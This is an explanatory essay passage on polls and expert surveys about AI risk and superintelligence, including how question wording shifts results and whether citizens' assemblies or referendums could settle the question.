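The 2023 figures may be out of date. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group repeated its survey in 2024. In November 2026, however, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still compared 241 AI models' answers to the extinction question with those researchers gave in 2023.

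### How fast researchers want AI to advance

Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic for humanity, if any change affected every project equally. The answers were:

- much slower: 5%
- somewhat slower: 30%
- the current speed: 27%
- somewhat faster: 23%
- much faster: 16%

In 2023, slightly more researchers wanted AI to speed up than to slow down. That balance seems to have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since the 2023 survey asked about AI progress in general and didn't offer stopping as an answer. But a shift in opinion would be unsurprising after the attack on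 Hugging Face and the doubling of speed at Anthropic.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Some thought certain safeguards could be worse than the problem. Academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than researchers at frontier companies, so statements by company employees, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, may not represent the whole field.

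A majority of the national security specialists surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) think the risk of an AI catastrophe is already at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The survey, which the Future of Life Institute supported, covered only 111 people.

### Polls on superintelligence itself

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the most detailed American poll. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defined "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The results were:

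- 30% thought nobody should ever develop it.
- 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.
- 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
- 16% held positions in between.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone as an opponent of the race except the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development. The other 95% included people who were unsure or content with ordinary commercial development.

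The poll's introduction may also have encouraged caution. Before giving their opinions, respondents read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman ability within "months or even weeks", and that critics warned of "extreme risks". But they also read that supporters expected "enormous benefits". Of the respondents, 58% said ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

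Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence again in late September 2026 and published the results on its own website. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the survey defined the technology as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion. With this shorter definition, 58% still opposed companies' plans to build it, and 61% expected people to keep little or no control over it. The firm had worked for the Future of Life Institute, so its survey is not a fully independent check.

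British opinion looks similar. In January 2025, YouGov polled about 2,300 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% supported banning the development of AI "smarter than humans".

Support for AI is much stronger in some countries than in the United States. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The question was about AI in general, and the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Still, American polls are poor evidence of what people worldwide want.

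### How wording changes the answer

The independent American polls of 2026 were mostly about the speed of AI development, not superintelligence. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five of them, run by news organizations and universities that do not campaign for a ban.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | Whether Americans' use of AI is speeding ahead too quickly, going too slowly or about right | 59% too quickly |
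| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | Whether companies should stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
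| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | Whether AI "is advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% supported stopping, two and a half times the share in the CBS poll. The two polls were about a week apart. The most likely reason for the gap is that Quinnipiac's wording included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes a stop sound temporary and gives a reason for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Supporters of prohibition could cite Quinnipiac's higher figure, but it measures support for a temporary stop rather than a permanent ban.

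Polls about AI's dangers also differ in what they ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). People can reasonably worry about something they think is unlikely, so a question about concern should get more agreement than one about likelihood.

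In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development to manage the risks, even though the alternative, which two in ten chose, was rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). There is less support for the international coordination that a treaty would require. A Fox News poll in May 2026 found voters almost evenly divided over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act alone.

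### How much voters care

Voters who oppose superintelligence may still choose candidates based on other issues, such as food prices. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any named AI. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found that 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026), but this does not show how they ranked AI among their own priorities.

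People who fear AI also keep using it. In the Yahoo News poll, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone can want help with an email without wanting a superintelligence, so using AI doesn't make their fear insincere, but it may mean they feel little urgency.

In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Republican politicians therefore have less reason to support a slowdown, even though 59% of Republicans said in The Economist's poll that AI was advancing too quickly.

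Voters are also unsure whom to trust with the decision. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either party to manage it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, respondents' top three choices to decide on superhuman AI were international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations, followed by AI companies.

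### Whether the two conditions are met

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in." The first condition is far from met. In 2023, 58% of AI researchers surveyed gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

There is no consensus among experts that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues write of "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat, but they cite a survey in which a minority of researchers, 38%, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Many of those researchers might still oppose a ban. The survey does show that the concern is widespread, and 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

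Public support in the United States is not strong either. Only 16% of respondents were willing to let development go ahead without special conditions. Another 34% were waiting for scientists to agree that superintelligence was safe, so such agreement could raise support to about half. Support could reach two-thirds if everyone whose views fell between those of these two groups joined them, though some might still object because of lost jobs or concentrated power.

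### Assemblies and referendums

Polls record quick answers to questions that many people have barely considered. A citizens' assembly gives a randomly chosen group time to hear experts, question them and debate before voting. Starting in 2016, Ireland convened 99 citizens to consider abortion law and other subjects. They recommended a much more liberal abortion law, and about two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change it required in a 2018 referendum.

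The public has had some say in how AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and OpenAI funded ten experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents in 2024 to discuss Europe's use of AI. None of these exercises covered whether superintelligence should be built.

Organizers could put that question directly to an international assembly. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change selected 100 people from around the world by lottery, which shows the method is possible, although the assembly had little visible effect on government negotiations. Members of an assembly on superintelligence could hear from Yudkowsky, Amodei and people with incurable diseases, then choose between never building it, building it only after scientists agree it is safe, and going ahead now. Their answer would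 have more influence if governments promised to respond to it. The organizers would also have to choose the experts fairly, because a biased panel could sway the result more easily than a biased poll question could.

A referendum would give the decision a clearer mandate. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start a nuclear power plant that was already complete. 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. A vote on superintelligence would have to come earlier, because the system might be dangerous before it is complete. A similarly narrow yes vote would also not be "strong" buy-in, so governments might require a two-thirds majority.

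The US Constitution does not provide for national referendums, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, lets voters pass state laws by ballot. A Californian vote could bind companies in the state, but Californians are about 0.5% of the people at risk.
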